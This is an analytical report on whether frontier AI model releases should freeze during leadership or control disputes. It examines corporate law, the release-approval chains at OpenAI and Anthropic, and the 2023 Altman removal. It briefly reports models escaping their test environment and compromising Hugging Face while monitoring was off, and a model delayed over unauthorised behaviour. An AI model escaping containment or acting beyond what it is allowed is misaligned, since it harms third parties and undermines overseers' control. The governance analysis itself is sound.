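# Should frontier AI model releases freeze during leadership or control disputes?

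## What counts as a release, a freeze and a dispute over control?

A frontier AI model is at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build such models, and someone inside the company gives final approval before a new one reaches the public. The power to approve or stop a release is called deployment authority. A freeze would temporarily suspend releases because of a dispute over who runs or owns the company, regardless of the model's test results.

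Suppose a company's board removes its chief executive on a Friday, four days before a planned model launch. Testing is finished and customers know the date. The removed executive was due to approve the launch and may claim to still have that authority. The timing is realistic, since OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. Whether the launch should go ahead depends on whether anyone has real grounds to doubt who is in charge, what exactly the company would release, and whether it could withdraw the release afterward.

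### Who runs a company

Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, which govern Anthropic and many other American companies, the board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do. A majority of the directors must be present for a vote, and a majority of those present decides, unless the company's own rules differ. The chief executive is an officer who runs the company day to day with authority from the board and the bylaws (the company's internal rules). If the office becomes vacant and the bylaws don't specify how to fill it, the board fills it. Some major transactions also need the shareholders' consent, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, but a product launch is ordinarily a business decision that the board can make or delegate.

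Shareholders come in mainly by choosing the board. Holders of voting shares elect the directors, and a majority of the votes can usually remove them, with or without cause. A company can separate votes from money, though, and the AI companies have gone a long way in doing so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing for its stock-market listing, describes these classes of stock among others:

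- Class A, which the public can buy, has one vote per share.
- Class N, which mostly belongs to strategic business partners, has no votes except where the law requires them.
- Class F is a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. It belongs to an entity that the seven co-founders own.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company, and elects a majority of the board.

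Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote their share, it is split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. A quarrel among the founders would therefore not deadlock a shareholder vote. It would matter more if the dispute were over who sits on the trust, because the trust chooses most of the directors.

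OpenAI, by contrast, has a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It had this power even though it held only 26% of the equity, slightly less than Microsoft, when the structure took effect in October 2025. All but one of the Foundation's directors were also due to sit on the company's board, so a dispute inside the nonprofit would reach the company almost at once.

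Both companies are public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions define these as for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty is loose in practice, because directors meet it if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve of it. A board could therefore probably defend either launching a model or waiting. The legal form does not determine who the directors are.

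### Five events, one of them a real gap in authority

A leadership dispute is a conflict over who validly holds the office of chief executive or director. A control dispute is a conflict over who owns the company or has the votes to choose its board. News coverage tends to describe both, and some events that are neither, as turmoil, so a freeze triggered by turmoil would cover far too many events.

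In an orderly succession, the chief executive announces a departure and the board picks a replacement. In Delaware an officer keeps the job until a successor takes over or the officer resigns or is removed, so throughout such a succession the company knows who its chief executive is.

Control can be just as clear after a sudden vacancy. If the chief executive dies, quits or loses the board's confidence over a weekend, and the board names an interim whom nobody disputes, the interim has whatever authority the office carries, including any authority over releases. The Tuesday launch fits this case if the removed executive does not contest the removal. An interim who knows little about the model may want a delay, and is entitled to order one. A problem would arise if the lab's safety policy named a person instead of an office as its approver, which is possible because each lab names its own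 approvers.

The situation is different when two people claim the same post. The removed executive might argue that the meeting lacked a quorum, or that one of the directors who voted had already resigned. If both claimants send instructions, the engineer who is supposed to start the launch can't tell whose instructions bind the company. The problem is worse when the rivals are directors. If shareholders vote to replace the board and the old directors reject the count, each group can appoint its own chief executive, and every approval further down is in doubt too.

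During a contested bid or sale, the sitting board usually keeps its authority over the company until the deal closes or the shareholders replace the directors. The dispute may give the board new reasons to hurry or delay a launch, but it doesn't change the board's power to decide. A public benefit corporation's board also has some room to resist a high offer. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a July ruling, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which the Delaware Court of Chancery declined to review the directors of such a corporation under the *Revlon* standard, a test for company sales that focuses on getting the best price.

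A dispute can also take the form of a long lawsuit over a company's structure. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over the direction it had taken. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Musk then announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). A suit like this challenges how a company came to have its present structure, while its directors and officers keep their posts. A freeze lasting as long as the case would have run for well over a year before the verdict, and the appeal would have left it with no end date. A court can restrict what the company does in the meantime, but the court's order would then define the limits.

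Of the five events, only rival claims to an office leave deployment authority unclear from the start. The others can lead to rival claims, for example when someone challenges an interim's appointment or when a bidder wins a vote that the incumbents refuse to recognise. A rule about freezes would have to cover the point at which rival claims arise, which may come weeks after the first headlines or not at all.

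### What a freeze might cover

A release makes a model, or a substantial new capability of one, available outside the company. California's frontier AI law, as published by Counsel Stack, similarly defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that definition, outside testers could keep working through a freeze, which seems right because their findings would be useful to whoever ends up in charge. The definition also excludes internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work.

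Releases differ in how much control the developer keeps over the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, laid out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API (customers' software sends requests to a model that stays on someone else's servers), downloadable, and fully open. The distinction that matters most for a freeze is whether people can download the model. A developer that serves a model through its own interface can monitor how people use it and revoke their access, an approach that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to earlier work on "structured access". The developer loses both powers once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

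The table ranks six acts from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Act | How the company could undo it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Security fix, or rollback to an earlier version | Restore the version it replaced | Usually little |
| Internal deployment | Cut off its own staff and systems | Work the model has done, and any damage it caused outside |
| Looser safeguards on a hosted model | Tighten them again | Whatever users obtained in the meantime |
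| Wider access to an existing hosted model | Close the new accounts | The same, from more users, plus customers who had come to rely on it |
| New frontier model, hosted | Withdraw it | The same, from capabilities that are new to the public |
| Open weights | No way to recall the copies | The model itself |

The top and bottom of this ranking are firm, but the order in between is a matter of judgment. An hour of loose safeguards on a model that can help build a weapon could do more lasting harm than a month of access to a new model with modest capabilities, because withdrawing access doesn't undo what someone has already done with the model's answers.

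The sources agree that an open-weight release cannot be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after such a release as irreversible, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which is sympathetic to openness, also treats the access as permanent, and proposes deferring a release where no safe form of it is possible. If a claimant who later loses the control dispute approves a release, the winner can shut down a hosted model but cannot recall open weights.

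Loosening a model's safeguards counts as a release when it makes a substantial capability available outside the company. For example, a model may be able to find flaws in other people's software while a filter keeps customers from using that ability. Removing the filter is a release, but it is easy to overlook because no new product appears, and a freeze on "new models" alone would not cover it.

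But a freeze on every change to a live model would also block fixes and rollbacks, leaving users with a known fault until the dispute ended. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a framework for correcting frontier models after deployment, with a range of responses and a separate discussion of emergency shutdown.

A freeze on releases wouldn't affect internal deployment, which can cause harm even though the company can, on paper, end it in minutes. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their environment during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of building and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. California requires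 large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use as well, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists continued development and internal use separately from deployment. A company in a leadership dispute could freeze every release and still be running its most dangerous model. Stopping internal use as well would be a much bigger intervention, since it would interrupt the company's research and some of its safety work.

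### Safety pauses and general slowdowns

A safety pause starts with something the company has learned about a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models and a hold on its largest planned run. The disclosure followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its upcoming Astra model might be "Critical" for cybersecurity.

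A general slowdown applies to the pace of the whole field and doesn't depend on one model failing a test. The nearest current example is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which the frontier AI companies signed together, although Axios noted in August 2026 that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which a developer pauses whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett call this trigger one of the main differences from a general moratorium. The developer stops training and deploying the model, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research. Other developers do much the same. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

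A dispute freeze starts when nobody can say who has deployment authority, and it ends when the rivals settle or a court decides between them. The model doesn't have to change for the freeze to end. A model could therefore stay frozen after passing every test, and if it failed one during the dispute, the end of the freeze wouldn't clear it for release.

A dispute over control can also affect a safety pause, because someone needs the authority to order the pause and later lift it. If the chief executive holds that power and two people claim to be chief executive, one may declare a pause that the other cancels. A release freeze would keep the model from going out during the dispute, but it wouldn't settle whose orders apply to a training run already under way.

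## Who can approve or stop a model release today?

OpenAI and Anthropic each state who makes the final decision in their frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which a company publishes how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to develop or release a model. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides, and a committee of the nonprofit parent's board can stop the release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. Neither framework has a rule for when the chief executive's office is vacant or two people claim it.

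The omission does little harm in most successions, because an undisputed interim executive can approve releases. If the removed executive contests the removal, whether a release can go ahead depends on who else has to agree to it, who can refuse, and whether an approval from before the dispute still stands.

### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still appears to govern release approvals. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But on September 1 the company was still classifying its Astra model under the framework, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 announcement.

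Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. If it has, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model or its users could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

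The group can only make recommendations. Appendix B of the framework leaves every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy, to "OpenAI Leadership", defined as the chief executive "or a person designated by them". The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any question the group has to decide. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, a provision meant to stop the group from blocking a release by delay. A chief executive could therefore skip the group's advice without breaking the procedure, but a High-capability model would still need sufficient safeguards.

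The process covers new models, but it also applies when a significant change in how OpenAI offers an existing model makes the earlier risk analysis out of date, such as publishing the weights or letting customers train the model further. Some agents that only OpenAI's own staff use are covered too. The chief executive's approval therefore matters for several less visible acts that a freeze might need to cover.

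The same person makes management's final decision on changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the ordinary decision process. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a model at the "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold. After its first warning about Astra on August 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded by September 1 that the model had reached the threshold, and it described the required safeguards in the announcement. If two people had claimed to be chief executive in those weeks, staff could not have settled the matter by reading the framework, because it did not yet specify the safeguards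 for a model at that threshold.

Above the chief executive is the board, which can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. Appendix B predates OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, which left a nonprofit board and a separate company board, but the committee's position is clear. In a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), who agreed not to object to the restructuring, OpenAI placed the committee in the nonprofit. Four paragraphs set out its powers:

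- Paragraph 8 requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, and not shareholders' financial interests. The same applies to the committee's own decisions.
- Paragraph 9 provides for a contract that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over what the company does about safety and security, including in developing and deploying models.
- Under paragraph 10, the chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, can observe all the company's board meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get. Zico Kolter was to be chair when the restructuring took effect.
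- Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even one within the applicable risk thresholds.

Paragraph 11 matters most here because under it the committee can stop a launch even if the model has not failed a test. If it were unclear who was chief executive, the committee could probably treat the lack of a valid decision-maker as a safety problem and hold the model back until the dispute ended. OpenAI would not need a new rule for that, only a committee willing to read its power this way. A challenger might object that a dispute over who holds an office is not a safety issue.

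The committee can refuse a release, but it cannot launch a model by itself, because it only has a right to approve someone else's action. Whether it must sign off on every launch depends on the contract, which the memorandum only summarises. Its members are also directors of the nonprofit, so a dispute over who sits on the nonprofit's board could put the committee's membership in doubt. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not require this for a change in the committee's members. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control of the company, but dismissing a chief executive is not ordinarily a change of control.

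The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on May 28, explains how OpenAI complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under it, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is the provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and the subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk there. For details of who approves a deployment, the framework refers readers back to Appendix B. A contested dismissal in San Francisco would not remove the Irish directors, who could still ask questions about a European launch, but they have no express power to make the final decision.

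OpenAI also commits in that framework to record why a model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might stop holding. It lists new capabilities from further training, riskier uses or integrations, and serious incidents as possible reasons to update a model's risk report, but it does not list a change in who accepts the risk.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) five times this year. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version listed on a page updated on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

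The policy is built around Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Internal specialists draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the deployment or development plans that depend on it can go ahead. They promptly share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which ordinarily learn of an approval after it has been made.

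The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, and interpreting the policy where it is unclear. Unlike OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the officer shares in the decision with the chief executive, and on a natural reading either of them can block a release by refusing to approve it. But the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it leaves open who appoints the officer and who can dismiss one. If the chief executive can do both, requiring the officer's approval offers less protection than it seems to.

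Approving a Risk Report also differs somewhat from approving a launch, because Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months and may release a new model between them. If that model is significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of it, but the policy doesn't set out a sign-off procedure for this analysis like the one for Risk Reports. For a launch between reports, the clearest source of authority is the officer's general duty to approve deployment decisions.

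The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds relatively little danger given the risks other companies' models already pose. For example, Anthropic might find that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and that its safeguards could not reliably prevent this. It might still favour a release because a competitor already sold an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The chief executive and the officer could not approve the report alone if that comparison played a major role, but they could if they relied on the strength of Anthropic's own safeguards.

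Someone has to judge how large a role the comparison played. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how the policy applies, so one of the two people whose power the extra step limits may also decide whether the step is necessary. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with the board, the Trust and at least 200 employees, so many people would see a doubtful call, but only after the approval.

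Apart from those cases, the Trust influences releases only indirectly. Since April 2026 it has had a right to regular briefings, and it can request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but the policy does not require Anthropic to delay a launch until they do. The Trust's larger power is to elect most of the directors, who can overrule or replace the chief executive. Using this power is slower than a veto, and directors do not have to follow the Trust's wishes on a particular launch.

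Amending Anthropic's policy takes more people than approving an ordinary release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Someone who gained control of the chief executive's office would therefore need the board's agreement to change the rules. This gives Anthropic some protection that OpenAI lacks. At OpenAI, the same person could change the approval procedure and then approve the model, unless the board or its committee intervened.

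### Other developers and Microsoft's licence

The other large developers tend to leave the decision to a group or a layer of management, judging by the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a corporate governance body to accept the safety case for any model that has reached a capability level the company considers critical before its general release. The February 2025 version listed several internal councils as examples of bodies that might review the company's response to such models. Meta and Microsoft also published frameworks that month. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, a leadership team approves the release or asks for more testing or stronger safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. xAI's August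 2025 *Risk Management Framework* provides for "risk owners" responsible for reducing particular risks, which is a narrower job than approving a release. Any of the four companies may have changed its arrangements since.

A council or leadership team can usually still meet when somebody is challenging the chief executive, but this advantage lasts only as long as the rival claimants leave its membership alone. Google DeepMind is protected in a different way because it is part of Google. The chief executive and board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would still have undisputed authority over the lab during a quarrel over who leads it.

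Microsoft also has a licence that could let it keep offering OpenAI's models during a freeze at OpenAI. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and it sells access to the models to its own cloud customers. If the Safety and Security Committee stopped OpenAI from launching a model, Microsoft could presumably keep serving the ones it already offered.

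It is much less certain whether Microsoft could launch a finished model that OpenAI was holding back. According to the October 2025 announcement, Microsoft has rights to model weights, but its ability to launch a new model would depend on when OpenAI has to hand it over and what conditions the full contract and any later amendment place on its use. If OpenAI adopted a freeze on its own, Microsoft might therefore still be able to release the model unless it agreed to respect the freeze.

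### Who would sign on Tuesday?

In the earlier example, the board removes the chief executive on a Friday, four days before a launch. We now assume that the executive calls the removal invalid.

At OpenAI, a lot depends on whether the chief executive approved the launch before being removed. If the approval came on Thursday, the chief executive clearly had the authority to give it that day. The *Preparedness Framework* has no rule that an approval lapses or needs renewal when the chief executive changes, so the launch would go ahead on Tuesday unless someone acted to stop it.

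If the approval was still outstanding, the interim chief executive would give it. The removed executive could send staff the opposite instruction. A third person might also claim the decision, because Appendix B allows a chief executive to designate someone else to make it. If the removed executive had designated the head of research in the spring, for example, that person might claim the power still applied. The appendix does not specify whether a designation ends when the person who made it leaves, or where the company must record it.

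Stopping the launch would be easier than approving it. Kolter's committee could hold the model back without deciding which claimant was chief executive, because its authority comes from the nonprofit's board, not management. If the company's board was united, it could also make the decision itself or confirm the interim chief executive's. But if the nonprofit's directors split into two groups that each claimed to be the board, the committee's order would be open to the same challenge as everyone else's. The parties would then need a court, because neither the framework nor the memorandum provides for another body to resolve the dispute.

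At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would still be in office on Monday morning. The officer could stop the release by refusing to approve it, whichever claimant was in the right. Approving it would give one claimant both required signatures and leave the other with one. An employee would therefore have a lot of influence over a fight for control of the company. Each claimant would also have a reason to appoint a new officer, and the policy provides no way to tell which appointment counts.

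An undisputed board could end the confusion by confirming an interim chief executive. If marginal risk analysis made the board's approval mandatory, the directors would have to take a position on the launch anyway. Authority would then be clearer than in the ordinary case, because the board that approved the Risk Report would also be entitled to choose the chief executive. This works less well if the dispute is about who sits on the Trust, because the Trust could not give an approval that everyone accepted, and rival trustees might each try to elect directors.

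Earlier approvals cause the same difficulty at Anthropic as at OpenAI. A chief executive may have approved a Risk Report, and the release plans that depended on it, a month before being removed. The policy does not withdraw that approval when the person who gave it leaves.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework specifies whether the engineer who has to start the launch should proceed or wait when two people give contradictory orders. Employees at both companies can, however, report suspected violations. OpenAI covers this in a separate policy on raising concerns, while Anthropic's staff can report anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer.

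### Has anyone used these powers?

Written powers are of little use if nobody can exercise them under pressure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every developer publicly answer three questions: who inside the organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes; who outside checks the decision and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer must name a person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number someone else can measure. It must also identify a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that there has been none. The paper calls a stopping power that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

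The table applies these four requirements to the documents and events of the past two years.

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A person who owns the decision | The chief executive or a designee, by title. The California memorandum names the committee's first chair. | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, by title |
| A date | April 15, 2025 for the framework; October 27, 2025 for the memorandum | July 8, 2026 for version 3.4 |
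| A number someone else can measure | No required count of release decisions that somebody challenged, changed or stopped | Deadlines for reports and reviews, but no such count |
| A stop used or tested | Management delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 | The chief executive announced a pause in new frontier releases in November 2026 |

Both companies are good at providing dates but poor at providing numbers. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative figure, because it would show whether objections have any effect before a stop becomes necessary. Anthropic commits to an outside review of its procedures about once a year. A reviewer could usefully check whether both officials signed when they should have, but that would tell the public little about how often either refused.

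There is better evidence than a year ago of companies stopping their own work on models. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 over its researchers' security concerns, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and would not generally release new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

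Both stops had commercial costs, but in each case management was restraining its own company. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI announced its delay itself after Sam Altman had joined other leaders in calling for a slowdown. Beaumont does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The committee may have been involved privately, but there is no public sign that it or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has halted a release over a chief executive's objection. A disputed removal would test whether they could, probably while a claimant insisted that the launch go ahead.

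Whoever is in charge also decides when either pause ends. OpenAI, for example, said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The people with authority to stop a model also need to know that something is wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the ability to detect a problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time as parts of control. OpenAI's detection was poor before the Hugging Face breach. Its engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work requires. Fast alerts are a clear improvement, but they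 would be less useful if the people receiving them did not know who had the authority to order a stop.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person to own each decision, "not a committee, function, or title", so that someone can answer for it later. This requirement fits leadership disputes badly, because a policy that names a person instead of an office causes trouble once that person loses the job. OpenAI and Anthropic use titles, which falls short of the requirement but is safer in a succession. A company could keep the accountability and avoid the succession problem by giving the power to an office and publishing who holds it.

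Outsiders have less power than any of the insiders. At Anthropic, external reviewers can publish their disagreement with a Risk Report. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI brought in assessors from four organisations in November 2026 to evaluate its models and safeguards. Neither company's framework gives an outside evaluator a veto. Governments can exert pressure without formal power to approve releases. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). California's attorney general has a firmer position because OpenAI has agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court will resolve disputes under the memorandum, but paragraph 11 gives the power to halt a release to the committee, not the attorney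 general.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also accept a test watched by independent observers as evidence that a company's stopping powers work, so the company need not wait for a crisis to find out. A safety drill could be one such test, but OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the *Preparedness Framework* gave drills a lower priority in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts can show whether a user can get past a filter, but not whether staff would stop a launch on the committee's orders if a person claiming to be chief executive told them to carry on.

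## What happened to releases when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive?

OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back late the following Tuesday. In between, the company had two interim chief executives, and nearly all its staff threatened to leave. It also opened ChatGPT's voice feature to free users, but paying users already had the feature, so this widened access and did not release a new frontier model. The episode is still unusually useful because witnesses in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI testified about it under oath in 2026.

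### Who was in charge, day by day

OpenAI's current approval chain did not exist at the time of the removal. The nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit company and chose its chief executive, and an internal Deployment Safety Board reviewed new models before release. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out after the removal that the directors could also halt the company's work on artificial general intelligence. It is less clear who gave final approval to a release, but under ordinary company law it would have been the chief executive, subject to the board.

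| Dates in 2023 | Formal chief executive | Who could get things done |
|---|---|---|
| Until midday on November 17 | Sam Altman | Altman |
| November 17 to 19 | Mira Murati, interim | Murati and other executives, who wanted Altman back |
| November 19 to 21 | Emmett Shear, interim | Managers and engineers, nearly all of them threatening to leave |
| November 21 to 29 | Altman's return agreed but not yet formal | Altman |

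The paperwork for the removal was in order. Four directors (Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley) signed a document on November 16 that ended Altman's employment and named Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). They told Altman the next day. He promised to support an interim successor but changed his mind within hours, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quit that evening after the board removed him as its chair.

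For managing releases, Murati was a sensible choice because she knew the models and the staff and had the formal authority to approve or stop a launch. But she didn't defend Altman's removal, which had put her in the job. Toner later testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive", and by Sunday evening Murati was working on Altman's return, exchanging 78 text messages with him over 14 hours.

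In those messages she also confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman. Field doesn't say what job she gave him. An interim chief executive can ordinarily hire staff but can't install a new chief executive against the board's wishes, so the rehiring probably gave Altman no authority over releases. An engineer who heard about it on Sunday could easily have thought it did.

Late that night the board replaced Murati with Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. He wrote in a post, reproduced in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), that he had accepted after a few hours' thought. According to Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023), he had publicly supported a slowdown in AI development, though he said he wanted to keep commercialising OpenAI's models. This second replacement mattered more for releases than the first.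 Shear could now stop any launch, but he would have had to learn what was due to launch from executives who wanted him gone.

On Monday, November 20, OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had announced overnight that it was hiring both men. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees eventually signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed although he had voted for the removal four days earlier. If Shear had ordered a release stopped, the order would have had to be carried out by people who had just told the board they were ready to quit.

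Just after 10 p.m. on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman to return under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. Shear had been in office for about 72 hours (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement as OpenAI*). The company did not formally reinstate Altman until November 29, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos*. A freeze would therefore have lasted five days if it ended with the deal, or twelve if it ended with the formal reinstatement.

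A freeze might not have started at all. Altman campaigned for the board to reverse its decision, but as far as the public record shows, he did not argue that his removal was invalid and that he was still chief executive. The employees called on the directors to resign, so they accepted that the directors held office. Formal authority passed from Altman to Murati to Shear without a gap, but the staff were no longer willing to follow it. A freeze triggered only by rival claims to an office would have missed the crisis that people proposing a freeze are most likely to have in mind.

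### What OpenAI shipped and what it postponed

On the Tuesday, Peter Deng, a vice president of product, told staff that it was time to "get back to shipping". His note, which Bloomberg reviewed for *OpenAI Encourages Staff to Focus on Work Despite Boardroom Chaos* (2023), also announced that ChatGPT users would get free access to voice, which lets them talk to the chatbot and hear it answer. Subscribers had had voice since September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI staff make jokes about CEO drama as they announce new ChatGPT* (2023), so OpenAI had already seen how people used it for about two months. If something had gone wrong, the company could have withdrawn it from free users.

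Bloomberg doesn't name the person who approved the release. A person familiar with the matter said the company had planned it beforehand, so probably either someone approved it before November 17 or the product team considered it too routine to need the chief executive's approval. Shear was formally in charge that day and could have stopped it, but it isn't public whether he knew about it in advance.

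The dispute gave managers an extra reason to go ahead with the release. Deng's note was part of an effort to show that OpenAI was still operating while its customers were considering competitors. About 100 of them had reportedly approached Anthropic (Fortune, 2023). None of this proves that anyone rushed the release, but a manager with doubts about it would have found it harder to raise them that Tuesday.

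Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Announces ChatGPT Voice Is Now Available to All* reported that Brockman said on X that ChatGPT's voice feature had reached all free users. He had resigned from OpenAI on Friday, and Microsoft had announced on Sunday that it was hiring him, so his post was misleading about who was running OpenAI.

There is no sign that OpenAI's engineers stopped making changes to the live service. During the crisis, an OpenAI staff member posting as logankilpatrick assured outside developers that the company was prioritising stability and security and that engineers were on call. Engineers may have informally held back some changes, but they were still doing maintenance on a live database on the afternoon of November 21, when the work knocked out both copies that OpenAI's main service read from. That service also handled logins across the company's products, and at the worst point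 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. The disruption lasted about three and a half hours, according to OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT*.

After the outage, OpenAI stopped similar maintenance until further notice and promised to review such work in advance. This is the only halt to production changes that the company documented from that week, and it was a response to the outage, not to the chief executive's removal. The write-up doesn't connect the outage with the leadership crisis or the voice release. It may have been bad luck, but most employees had the week off for Thanksgiving, which would have been a good reason to postpone risky maintenance even if Altman had still been chief executive.

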